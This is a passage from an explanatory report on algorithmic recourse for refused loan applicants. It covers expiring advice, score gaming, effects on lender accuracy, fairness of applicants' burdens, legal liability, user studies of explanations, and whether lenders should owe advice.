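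The lender could ask about the applicant's health, family and plans to give better advice. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices. People tell their lawyers such things, but lenders, unlike lawyers, generally have no duty to act in the interest of the person confiding in them.

Applicants also have needs besides the loan. An applicant could sensibly give up the loan and take the lower-paid job if it comes with much better health insurance. An applicant who empties their savings to qualify will have less to fall back on if something goes wrong.

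Finally, lenders usually decide what rate to charge as well as whether to approve a loan. The lender might approve the applicant at 205 points but charge a much higher rate than at 230. Someone who wants only a low-rate loan would learn little from advice on reaching the cut-off, and might not realise that a better rate was available at a higher score.

### Advice that expires

Lenders retrain their models as the economy and their customers change. Paying down the cards would bring the applicant to 205 points, only five above the cut-off. If a new version of the table gave 60 points for low utilisation instead of 70, the applicant would have 195 points after paying down the cards and would still be refused.

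Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested how often advice stops working when a model is replaced. They trained a model, generated advice for everyone it refused, then trained a second model of the same type on changed data and checked whether it would approve people who had followed the advice exactly. Their only lending data were 900 German credit records, which changed because errors were corrected rather than because time had passed.

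The share of advice that retraining invalidated varied widely with the type of model and the method used to generate the advice. With logistic regression, retraining invalidated 8 percent of the advice from the method of Ustun and colleagues and 4 percent from that of Wachter and colleagues. With random forests, the figures were 35 and 37 percent. With a support vector machine, another standard type of model, they were 100 percent and zero. Advice based on a causal model did not reliably last longer, and with a random forest, retraining invalidated 96 percent of it.

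Retraining a model can invalidate recourse advice even when the model is accurate. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, the logistic regressions were about 95 percent accurate in both years, yet retraining invalidated nearly all the advice. Rawal and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that advice that asks for smaller changes is more likely to become invalid. The usual methods look for the smallest sufficient change, which leaves people just past the cut-off, where a small shift in the model can mean they no longer qualify.

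One remedy is to aim further past the cut-off. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed a method called ROAR, which looks for a change that would still work if the model moved against the applicant:

minimise over x″, maximise over δ:  ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″)

Here x is the applicant's current data and x″ the data after following the advice. The model's weights are w, and δ is a small change in them. The term ℓ penalises advice that does not lead to approval, c is the burden on the applicant, and λ sets how much that burden counts. The software finds the small change in the model that most undermines the advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats.

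The table shows the results for logistic regression. The small-business data cover 2,102 Californian loans made between 1989 and 2012. Cost is the total size of the recommended changes after rescaling the features, not an amount of money or time.

| Data | Method | Advice still valid after retraining | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Wachter and colleagues | 54% | 1.02 |
| German credit | Ustun and colleagues | 53% | 0.85 |
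| German credit | ROAR | 94% | 3.13 |
| Small business | Wachter and colleagues | 31% | 3.57 |
| Small business | Ustun and colleagues | 16% | 1.50 |
| Small business | ROAR | 98% | 3.14 |

ROAR's advice lasted much longer, but it required about three times as much change from applicants on the German data and twice as much as the less demanding method on the small-business data. It required slightly less change there than the method of Wachter and colleagues, but not on a second measure that used simulated judgments about which changes are harder. The small-business loans span 23 years, so the models probably changed more than a bank's model does between ordinary updates.

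Some of the extra effort asked of applicants arises because methods fail to find the best advice. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, give a method that provably finds the best robust advice for models such as logistic regression. They compared methods by a "price" that combines the risk that the advice fails with the effort of following it. ROAR's price was at least 21 percent above the optimum on the two loan datasets, and in one case about 26 times the optimum. For logistic regression on the small-business data, the new method could find advice that survived every model change they allowed for, but no method could guarantee this for neural networks.

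For the applicant with 180 points, robust advice might be to aim for 215 instead of 205. The higher target could be worthwhile if they need a year to save the money. If they can pay tomorrow, the lender would do better to give them the 205-point target with an expiry date.

### Raising the score without becoming safer

The applicant could also borrow $3,000 from a relative to pay down the cards. The credit report would show lower balances and the score would rise to 205, but the applicant would owe as much as before. Paying from savings would save interest, but it would also use up money that could have covered a missed pay cheque.

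A scoring model can use features that predict repayment without causing it. High credit utilisation, for example, may be partly a sign of unstable income, which lowering utilisation does not fix. Researchers call it gaming when someone changes the prediction without changing what it is supposed to predict. An applicant can do this without intending to deceive anyone, simply by following the lender's advice.

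Recourse advice can stop working if enough people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose model favours applicants with a lot of activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Rejected applicants learn this and use tools that generate activity automatically. The activity then no longer indicates skill, so the next version of the model stops favouring it and rejects them again.

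In a test based on college grades rather than lending data, researchers retrained the model on data that included people who had followed the advice. Acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80 percent for standard counterfactuals and for advice that considered only causal links between features. It did not fall for advice limited to causes of better grades. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier, so the test shows how severe the problem can be, not how often it occurs.

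### Can good advice make a lender less accurate?

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that if a model is already as accurate as possible, offering recourse increases its errors even when everyone who follows the advice truly improves.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, and refuses 100 people who each have a 10 percent chance. About 10 of them would have repaid, so the lender makes about 10 mistakes. It then tells all 100 how to reach the cut-off, and they do. Each now has a 50 percent chance of repaying, so the lender approves them all, and about 50 default. Mistakes rise from about 10 to about 50 because the lender could be fairly sure each applicant would default before the advice, but can only guess afterwards. If the applicants had raised their scores without becoming more likely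 to repay, about 90 would default.

In a simulated example, the error rate rose from about 10 percent to 31 percent when applicants really improved and to 50 percent when they gamed the system. Errors also rose in most tests on home-equity loan data, although the researchers had to simulate who would repay after following the advice. The results for another credit dataset were too noisy to show whether errors rose.

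However, a count of errors leaves out much of what advice is meant to achieve. In the example of 100 people, 50 now repay their loans, whereas only 10 could have done so before. The count also gives equal weight to refusing a good borrower and lending to a bad one, although a default usually costs a lender far more. A lender that sets its cut-off where it expects to break even would, on average, break even on people who truly improved to that point but lose money on those who gamed the score. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against advice that takes applicants only as far as the cut-off than against advice in general.

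The default itself is still a serious harm. A borrower who emptied their savings to qualify and then defaulted could be worse off than if the lender had simply refused them.

Fokkema and colleagues also show that a lender may respond by raising the cut-off. If it expects anyone within 25 points of qualifying to gain 25 points, it can raise the cut-off from 200 to 225. The applicant with 180 points would gain 25 and still be refused with 205. Someone with 200, who would have qualified before, would now need another 25. If people only game the score, they do extra work and the lender's decisions stay the same. If they improve their ability to repay, the same people get loans but repay more often, which helps the lender and perhaps the borrowers.

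The researchers conclude that recourse is unsuitable for wide use unless it is almost always beneficial. This standard is very demanding, since refusing people without advice also has drawbacks.

### Recommending only real improvement

Another response is to change the aim of the advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, look for the cheapest action that would make a good outcome sufficiently likely:

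minimise cost(a), subject to P(good outcome | applicant's data, action a) ≥ γ

For a loan, the good outcome would be repayment, and γ is the required probability of repayment. The method considers only actions on the causes of repayment, so it would not suggest moving debt to a relative. If γ is 95 percent and the lender approves anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is above 50 percent, a suitably designed model will approve at least 90 percent of those who follow the advice. Setting γ well above the lender's cut-off also reduces the problem that Fokkema and colleagues found, because applicants no longer stop where the model is least certain.

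In a partly simulated test of hiring programmers, standard methods recommended more GitHub activity, which left applicants no better qualified. A method designed to improve applicants' qualifications recommended a degree or more experience. Its advice also remained valid under other models of similar accuracy, while the standard advice often did not. But a degree costs far more than extra GitHub activity. The tests did not include lending.

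The method is hard to apply mainly because it requires knowing what causes repayment, which lending records alone do not establish. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal relationships, and they propose advice that works with high probability instead. For now, a lender could at least leave out advice it has good reason to think is only cosmetic.

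### Who picks the advice?

An applicant usually has several routes to approval, and whoever writes the letter chooses which ones to mention. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose a counterfactual that leads to its most profitable interest rate. It could also recommend paying off credit cards with one of its own loans when the applicant could use savings instead.

Listing several routes would help, as would an online tool that lets people try different changes. Barocas and colleagues also want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest. But disclosing the method is useful only if the method actually finds the easier routes, and a lender can also interfere with it so that it doesn't.

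Many programs search for a counterfactual by starting from the applicant's data and changing it step by step towards approval. They can stop at a solution that requires large changes even when smaller ones would be enough. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a model's builder can exploit this weakness in four common methods. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) explains how this could hide discrimination. The builder trains the model so that the search recommends equally large changes for two groups, but much smaller changes after a slight, secret adjustment to the starting data. The builder can then make that adjustment only for favoured applicants, while an auditor who runs the ordinary search sees equal treatment.

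These were laboratory demonstrations on neural networks, and they don't show that lenders do this. The obvious defence is a search that is guaranteed to find the smallest permitted change, where the model allows such a search.

### Unequal costs between groups

Advice can burden one group more than another even when no one manipulates it. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research on credit and reoffending predictions in which some demographic groups had to change more features, and by larger amounts, to get the same improvement. The differences came from how the models' decision boundaries fitted the groups' data, not from deliberate discrimination.

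An average taken only over refused applicants can hide part of this burden. Suppose refused applicants in two groups must each pay off $3,000 to qualify, but the lender refuses 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. The average cost per refused applicant is the same in both groups, but the average across all applicants is $600 in the first group and $1,200 in the second. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) therefore proposes counting everyone, including those the model approves at once.

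How hard it is for an applicant to follow recourse advice may be hard to measure. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) searches for the approved profile closest to the applicant's, but the same distance can require very different sacrifices. If one group has less wealth, paying off $3,000 will usually be harder for its members.

Some researchers would train the lending model itself to equalise the effort applicants need to qualify, while limiting the loss of accuracy. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) notes that methods designed for credit scoring, with an explicit analysis of credit risk and profit, are still underdeveloped. Leaving applicants without advice would not remove the inequality, because qualifying would take the same effort and fewer people would know how to do it.

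### What could a lender be liable for?

The best-established legal risk for US lenders is liability for deception. In 2021 the CFPB sued the online lender LendUp, which had told borrowers that repaying on time and taking its free courses would earn them better loans. According to the complaint, 140,000 repeat borrowers paid the same or a higher interest rate after reaching a higher level of its program. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the credit-information company Credit Karma had told people they were "pre-approved" for offers when, for many of those offers, almost a third of applicants were refused. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million.

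Both companies settled, so the cases show that regulators will act on such claims, but not how courts would judge them. Neither case concerned a refusal letter, but "pay down your cards and you will qualify" is a similar claim, and a lender that made it knowing its model was about to change would have trouble defending it. "We would have approved you on 3 March with these balances" is much safer, because later changes to the model cannot make it false.

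Courts have also dealt with advice given instead of a refusal notice, as in Tonja Treadway's case. A lender can avoid this problem by sending both the notice and the advice.

The idea that advice is a binding promise has much less support. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues propose that the law should treat a counterfactual this way, so that anyone who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. The fear has some basis, though, because an applicant could argue that an unconditional "we will approve you" was a promise under ordinary contract law. König and colleagues add that a lender that guarantees advice that doesn't lead to real improvement would commit itself to decisions it knows are wrong.

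Lenders might also worry about the Credit Repair Organizations Act, a 1996 federal law against abusive credit-repair businesses. It covers companies that offer, for payment, to improve people's credit records or advise them on how to do so. It bans misleading claims and charging before the work is complete. Courts have applied it beyond traditional credit-repair firms. In *Stout v. FreeScore* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it covered a company selling credit scores and monitoring because of how the company had advertised them.

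The Act exempts banks and credit unions. Other lenders are exempt only when they help customers restructure debts owed to the lender. But free advice in a refusal letter does not seem to be a service provided in return for payment, so the risk looks small unless a lender charges for the advice or sells it as part of a package.

The remaining worry is commercial, because recourse advice can reveal the lender's scoring table. If the lender tells the applicant that lower utilisation would be worth 70 points instead of 45, it reveals two entries. Enough letters would reveal most of the rest, and an unrestricted online tool could reveal them much faster. Researchers have shown that people can reconstruct some models by querying them repeatedly, which is why Barocas and colleagues doubt that lenders will let applicants explore their models freely. Losses from refusal letters do not seem to have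 been documented so far. A lender can reduce the risk by giving target balances instead of points and limiting how many changes a person can test.

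## Do explanations and advice help refused applicants?

An explanation could help the applicant with 180 points understand the refusal better, find and correct a mistake, or get credit later. Researchers have tested the first of these far more than the other two, usually on volunteers looking at invented applications. The results are mixed, and an explanation that helps with one of these can make another harder.

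### Spotting mistakes in a refusal

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on explanations for credit decisions. The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each of them five decisions about hypothetical applicants. Participants imagined that they were the applicant and either accepted or challenged each decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

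Two of the five decisions, an approval and a refusal, were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals. In the first, the algorithm had counted a debt collection account that the applicant never had. In the second, it used only debt collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant received one of four explanations, chosen at random:

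- all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants;
- only the features the algorithm had used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt;
- a combination of these two, covering the features the algorithm had used;
- the same combination plus the algorithm's decision rule, such as "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

The table gives the percentage of participants for the first explanation, and the difference from it in percentage points for the others.

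| Outcome | All the data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged decisions correctly, average of all five | 82 | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one feature | 77 | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51 | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important feature | 67 | +18 | +16 | +18 |
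| Thought the information was sufficient | 62 | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72 | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were better at identifying the feature that mattered most. They also felt more confident about challenging a wrong decision, but they were less likely to challenge one that rested on bad logic. Showing people the decision rule reduced these challenges the most. When it was added to the combined explanation, the share who challenged the refusal based on one feature fell from 71 to 59 percent. Belton and colleagues suspect that people who see the rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

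The experiment did not include counterfactuals or recourse advice. The decision rule is the closest to them, because it also tells people where the threshold is. A letter about card balances might similarly lead the applicant with 180 points to accept the lender's scoring and start saving, when they had good grounds to object. This effect would matter most under laws that let people contest the decision itself. A US applicant can dispute wrong data in a credit report, but has no general right to make a lender change a lawful scoring rule.

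The result for wrong data is more encouraging, since over 90 percent of every group noticed the false debt collection account. But the researchers had put the applicant's true profile next to the data the algorithm used. A real applicant would first have to get their credit file and then persuade someone to correct it. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much any of the four explanations helped.

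The other two wrongful refusals are more debatable. The researchers called them wrong because their own predictions suggested that the applicant would not miss a payment. A real lender might defend refusing someone with a recent debt in collection, whatever their income.

### Are counterfactuals easy to understand?

Studies have not consistently found that counterfactuals, such as "With lower card balances, we would have approved you," help people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews earlier experiments. In one, counterfactuals helped people predict an app's decisions better than causal explanations or no explanation did. In another, on a simulated app that advised diabetics about insulin, people who saw counterfactuals predicted new cases no better than people who saw no explanation.

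The form of the counterfactual can matter a great deal. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave 252 US adults a series of mock loan refusals with explanations. Half the explanations named an exact value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The others gave a range that would lead to approval, such as $412 to $1,013. Participants then had to pick the change most likely to lead to approval, predict the result of a new application, and identify which feature could cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

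People who saw exact values answered an average of 5.46 of 12 questions correctly, compared with 9.24 for people who saw ranges. Many who saw exact values assumed that an application close to the example would also succeed, which was not always true. Showing the explanation as a table, text or a diagram made no clear difference to understanding.

Ranges contain more information, so some advantage is unsurprising, but this one is large. It suggests that "30 percent utilisation or less" would help the applicant with 180 points more than "30 percent". A range would be even more useful with a model that approves, refuses and then approves again as utilisation falls, like the XGBoost example earlier. However, the study compared two kinds of counterfactual, so it does not show that either is better than a list of reasons.

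Numbers may make explanations harder to understand. *Features of Explainability* (2022) tested 127 people on an automated system that judged whether someone was over the drink-driving limit. Participants understood explanations about categories better than those about quantities. Much of the advice a lender could give, such as a target card balance, is about quantities.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who judged loan applications with an AI's help understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on features. These participants were in the lender's position, though, and a refused applicant may find a counterfactual about their own finances easier to follow. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), a game-based experiment, players who received counterfactuals rated their understanding of the feedback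 at 3.7 on average, compared with 4.1 for players who did not.

Ratings like these are not a reliable substitute for a test. In the FCA experiment, the explanations that made people more confident made their judgements worse overall. In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, by contrast, people who thought they understood the system tended to score higher.

Counterfactuals may do more for perceived fairness. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) describes a suitable comparison in which some people see only the factors behind a loan refusal and others also see three changes that would have led to approval. VanNostrand and colleagues describe two studies in which people rated explanations as fairest when they combined counterfactuals with the importance of each feature. In a third study, counterfactuals improved people's sense of justice, but the kind of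 decision affected it more.

A lender might value this effect because it could reduce complaints. But an applicant who thinks a refusal is fair has less reason to look for a mistake, so higher ratings are not always good for the applicant.

### Choosing what to do next

Understanding a counterfactual helps an applicant reapply only if it leads to a good plan. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested whether it does, using a simulated internship. Participants acted as careers advisers to students an employer had rejected. They saw the student's ratings in four skills and chose up to four courses, each raising one skill by one star. They aimed to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

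Some rejection letters gave a counterfactual, a set of ratings that would have been enough for acceptance. Others listed the three most important skills in order. In the first experiment, with 100 participants, 78.5 percent of plans based on counterfactuals succeeded, compared with 77.2 percent of those based on lists. The difference was not statistically significant.

The letters affected how long the plans took. When the timetable suited the counterfactual, students with successful plans needed an average of 2.00 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.08 with the list. When it did not, they needed 2.90 with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the list, although a two-semester plan was available. Most participants followed the counterfactual, even when the student urgently needed the internship to pay rent. Yet 74 percent said they preferred counterfactuals to lists, often because the instructions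 were more specific.

Offering two counterfactuals worked better. In an experiment with 102 participants, 88.1 percent of plans made with two counterfactuals succeeded, compared with 72.3 percent of those made with lists. People generally chose a counterfactual that suited the timetable and finished sooner than with a list, but they were again slower if neither suited it. VanNostrand and colleagues describe a loan study in which people also understood several counterfactuals better than one. Both results support giving more than one way to qualify in a refusal letter, and telling applicants that others may exist.

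But the lists in this experiment were much more useful than a typical US refusal notice. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the skills by their weight in the model, so a course in the top skill always gained the most. Students could also improve every skill. A notice that ranks features by shortfall can omit the most useful one, as it does for the applicant with 180 points. The experiment, in which lists did about as well as counterfactuals, therefore probably overstates how well refused borrowers would do with reasons alone.

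Another difficulty is that researchers often measure which explanation people would choose to give, rather than whether it helps applicants. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) compares counterfactuals with advice on how to act. Its participants played loan officers and ranked three possible explanations for each customer. Their rankings can help a lender write a letter its staff would be happy to send, but no customer had to act on the explanations.

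### Telling borrowers where they stand

Field experiments have tested whether information about credit changes what borrowers do with their money. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) describes an experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans. Some received quarterly emails telling them they could view their FICO score, a widely used US credit score. Others could also view it but didn't receive the emails.

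After a year, the emails had reduced the share of borrowers with a payment at least 30 days late, but by less than one percentage point, and had raised the average credit score by less than one point on a scale from 300 to 850. In a survey, people who had received the emails were also less likely to overestimate their score.

These averages include many people who never looked at their score, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The emails were cheap, and even a small reduction in late payments is useful across hundreds of thousands of borrowers. But an average gain of less than one point would lift very few refused applicants above a lender's cut-off.

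The experiment doesn't show what recourse advice would do, because these borrowers already had loans and were emailed about a score, not about a refusal or how to reverse it. Refused applicants might pay more attention because they want a particular loan, but they might also have less money to act on what they learn.

Telling people the consequences of a specific action had a larger effect in two other field experiments. Liao, Martin and Wang, in *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, examined warnings to borrowers that their repayment record would go to a credit registry. The warnings reduced default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points. They also made people 4.1 percentage points more likely to take up a loan, apparently in part because borrowers expected that a visible repayment record would get them better terms.

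This supports the idea that people respond when they know what lenders will see. However, the borrowers only had to repay a loan as agreed. Following recourse advice is often harder. For example, an applicant may have to find $3,000 to pay off a card.

Advice can also send people towards products that may not help them. Credit builder products are sold as a way to build a record of making payments, so they seem to address a refusal based on "length of credit history". The FCA's *Credit builder products* reports little evidence that the types it reviewed are effective for most consumers. If a lender told the applicant with 180 points just to "build your credit history", the applicant could end up spending money on one of these products.

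### What happens when refused applicants try again?

No published study appears to have given refused loan applicants advice and followed them to a later application. The CFPB's 2020 tech sprint produced prototype notices but did not test what applicants did with them. Even research on tailoring advice to individuals often doesn't involve real people. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, for example, simulated applicants' preferences because it had no feedback from real users.

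The closest evidence on reapplying comes from hiring. *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence* (Bapna, Benson and Funk, 2021) describes a study with a staffing company that varied the reason it gave rejected candidates. Women were less likely than men to apply for future positions after a rejection. The gap almost disappeared when the company cited "fit" instead of "quality", or gave no reason.

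The wording of a refusal can therefore affect who tries again. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons, so they cannot avoid discouraging applicants by being vague. Practical advice on how to qualify might make an accurate reason less discouraging, but the experiment does not show that it would. It also measured whether job candidates applied again, not whether they got a job.

Some borrowers may never see an explanation if they have to request it. In a survey by Bankrate, a personal finance site, only 10 percent of rejected borrowers asked why. Others may have learned the reasons anyway, because lenders often send them automatically. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that many people would use a right to request advice.

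A proper trial would randomly assign refused applicants to receive either the usual reasons or the same reasons with advice. Researchers would have to follow everyone, including people who never applied again, and record how long the others took to reapply, since some advice would be out of date by then. They would also need to count corrected errors separately from new approvals and record whether the new borrowers repaid.

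Measuring the success rate only among people who reapply could be misleading. Suppose 100 people receive reasons alone, 40 reapply and 15 get a loan. Another 100 receive reasons and advice, 20 reapply and 15 get a loan. The success rate among those who reapply doubles from 37.5 to 75 percent, but the advice has not helped any more people to borrow. It has spared 20 people a failed application, which is a benefit, but recourse advice is meant to help people qualify for a loan.

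## Should lenders owe recourse advice, and how could the duty be written?

Almost no borrower has a legal right to recourse advice. The case for creating one depends on what lenders owe the people they refuse, and on whether legislators could write a duty that lenders can carry out and supervisors can check.

### Planning around a refusal

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) bases its case for recourse on the way people plan their lives. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal upsets the whole plan, and the person can only make a new one if they know what would change the lender's decision.

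They call recourse a "modally robust" good, meaning one that brings a benefit in many possible situations, not only the actual one. Friendship is an example, because a friend would still be on your side if things went badly. Likewise, someone with recourse can get this refusal reversed and can count on reversing others, so they can plan without constant worry. For readers who put dignity first, the paper adds that respecting people means letting them set and pursue goals, which requires rules they can understand.

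This is a good argument for recourse, but a letter from one lender provides only part of the benefit. Learning that $3,000 less card debt would have been enough helps the applicant with 180 points plan for this loan, but the next lender uses a different table and may still refuse them. The advice may also expire without warning, so the applicant can't rely on it when planning.

Advice also doesn't give applicants the money they may need to follow it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve report on 2015 in which 46 percent of US adults could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. Few of them could find $3,000. Huang and Grote describe another moral basis for recourse, the capability approach, which starts from what people are actually able to do and be. On that view, advice that someone can't afford to follow presumably gives them no recourse.

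### A right to the rules

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, adjust one's behaviour to meet them, and get mistakes corrected. She argues that people have a right to explanations if these protect an important and widespread interest, nothing else protects it as well, and the burden is tolerable for everyone. She thinks this right applies to powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid, and she treats a credit decision as higher stakes than one employer's decision about a job application.

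Vredenburgh proposes general explanations rather than recourse advice for each person, because she thinks individually tailored explanations would cost too much. Institutions would explain their rules and what people usually need to do to meet them, and people would have access to free experts, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers.

This would work fairly well with the invented points table. An expert who knew the four features could tell the applicant that their card balance is the only one they can change quickly, though not how much to repay. General rules would be less useful with the XGBoost model described earlier, where lower utilisation did not always help.

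Vredenburgh's worry about cost is also weaker for lending than for most bureaucracies. A lender already holds the applicant's data and can run its model on an altered copy, so telling the applicant what the model would have approved costs almost nothing. The objection is stronger against personal guidance, which would require the lender to learn about the applicant's savings, health and family at much greater cost.

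### Do lenders owe more than a correct decision?

One could argue that a lender owes applicants an accurate and lawful decision, but not advice on how to qualify. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) support part of this view in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that in most cases people have no right to an explanation because it would be superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to protect what matters. In lending, an audit might work better, because an auditor who examines ten thousand decisions can find a pattern of discrimination that no single refusal letter would reveal.

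But an audit of the model won't show that a credit bureau has lost one person's oldest account, and often only the applicant would notice. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a right. That seems doubtful for credit, where each decision depends on a personal file that the applicant knows better than the lender does.

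This reply supports giving applicants reasons more than it supports giving them advice. A furniture shop doesn't have to teach customers how to afford a sofa, and the objection that lenders shouldn't have to coach applicants either is strongest when the applicant's file is correct and the decision is lawful.

A shopper can see the price of a sofa, but the applicant with 180 points can't see the cut-off or the table, and only the lender can supply them. Telling this person that they would have qualified with $3,000 less card debt is closer to showing a price than to coaching. Lenders plausibly owe applicants that fact about the decision, but not advice on where to find $3,000 or whether to borrow at all. Those choices are the applicant's business, and a company that sells loans is a poor adviser on either.

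### Who gets the blame?

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object that recourse advice shifts responsibility from the lender to the applicant. They imagine a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke the fire regulations. The landlord tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed fountains there. This is true, and the tenants could follow the advice in their next flat, but telling them so is absurd. Advice to a refused applicant can similarly take for granted that the lender's model is fair.

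Venkatasubramanian and Alfano share some of this concern, because people who don't follow overly burdensome advice may feel they have only themselves to blame. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that recourse usually begins after the standard is fixed, so applicants learn how to meet it but have no say in setting it.

The fire example works because the landlord did something wrong. If the lender did nothing wrong, withholding advice doesn't relieve the applicant of any burden. The applicant must still qualify, but has to guess how. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also point out that wealthy and well-connected people already have recourse, since they can hire lawyers or call in favours. A general duty would spread that advantage more evenly.

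### Why advice cannot replace reasons

The worry about blame is much more serious if the lender sends only advice. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses mainly because of age. The bank could truthfully write that it would have approved someone five to ten years younger, or that it would have approved this person with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Only the second statement is recourse advice, and it omits the bank's reliance on age, the fact most likely to support a complaint.

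One refusal may have thousands of true counterfactuals, which are changes to the application that would have led to approval, and the lender can search them for a convenient one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking, after p-hacking, the practice of trying different statistical analyses until one gives a publishable result. A law that accepted advice in place of reasons would therefore let a discriminating lender lawfully conceal what it did.

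Advice can also hide errors in a credit file. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a sensible safeguard, a letter telling applicants to appeal if they think they already match the profile that would lead to approval, and otherwise to make the changes by a stated date. But this wouldn't help the applicant with 180 points if the bureau had lost their oldest account. The advice concerns card balances, which the file records correctly, so only the reasons for refusal would prompt the applicant to check their credit history.

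### What each duty would give the applicant

Suppose again that this applicant owes $6,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000, and that repaying $3,000 would raise the score to 205.

| Duty | What the applicant would receive | Main cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | "Length of credit history; number of recent inquiries" | Little beyond current US practice |
| Only reasons the applicant can change | "Number of recent inquiries; card utilisation" | Deciding what people can change |
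| All principal reasons, marked as changeable or not | "Length of credit history (changes only with time); number of recent inquiries (can improve if you make fewer applications)" | The same |
| Reasons and one tested counterfactual | The two reasons, and "If you had owed $3,000 on your cards instead of $6,000, we would have approved you" | Searching for the change, testing it, and revealing part of the scoring table |
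| Reasons and advice honoured for a fixed period | The two reasons, and "If you repay $3,000 within 90 days and nothing else gets worse, we will approve you" | Making some loans that an updated model would refuse |
| Reasons, and notice if no action would have been enough | The two reasons only, because repaying $3,000 would have been enough | A search thorough enough to rule out every route |

Listing only changeable reasons would put card utilisation in the letter but leave out the main reason for the refusal, which would break the current US rule against omitting a principal reason. Marking which reasons the applicant can change avoids this, but utilisation ranked third, so a two-reason notice would still leave it out. The lender would have to give a longer list or add features after testing whether changing them could alter the decision, as Cheon and colleagues do.

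Someone also has to decide which of an applicant's circumstances count as changeable. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account, and a person with a large student loan may never be able to pay it down. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would have panels of affected people and experts make this decision rather than programmers.

A tested counterfactual gives the applicant the missing number, and a lender that uses a points table can produce one with little effort. The refusal letter should also give the date of the decision and mention that there may be other ways to qualify.

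Advice would be much more useful for planning if lenders honoured it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano compare this to the rule against retroactive laws. Someone who met the stated conditions before the advice expired would get the benefit even if the standard had since risen. They also consider a more generous version, in which the milder of the old and new standards applies.

The cost depends on how much the model changes. Suppose 1,000 people take up such offers, an updated model would refuse 100 of them, and this leads to 10 extra defaults at $4,000 each. The lender loses $40,000, or $40 per offer. That might be tolerable in an ordinary year, but in a recession many outstanding offers could turn bad at once, just when the lender needs to tighten its standards. A compulsory honour period would have to be short, or include an exception for such events, which would make the promise less reliable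 when applicants most need it.

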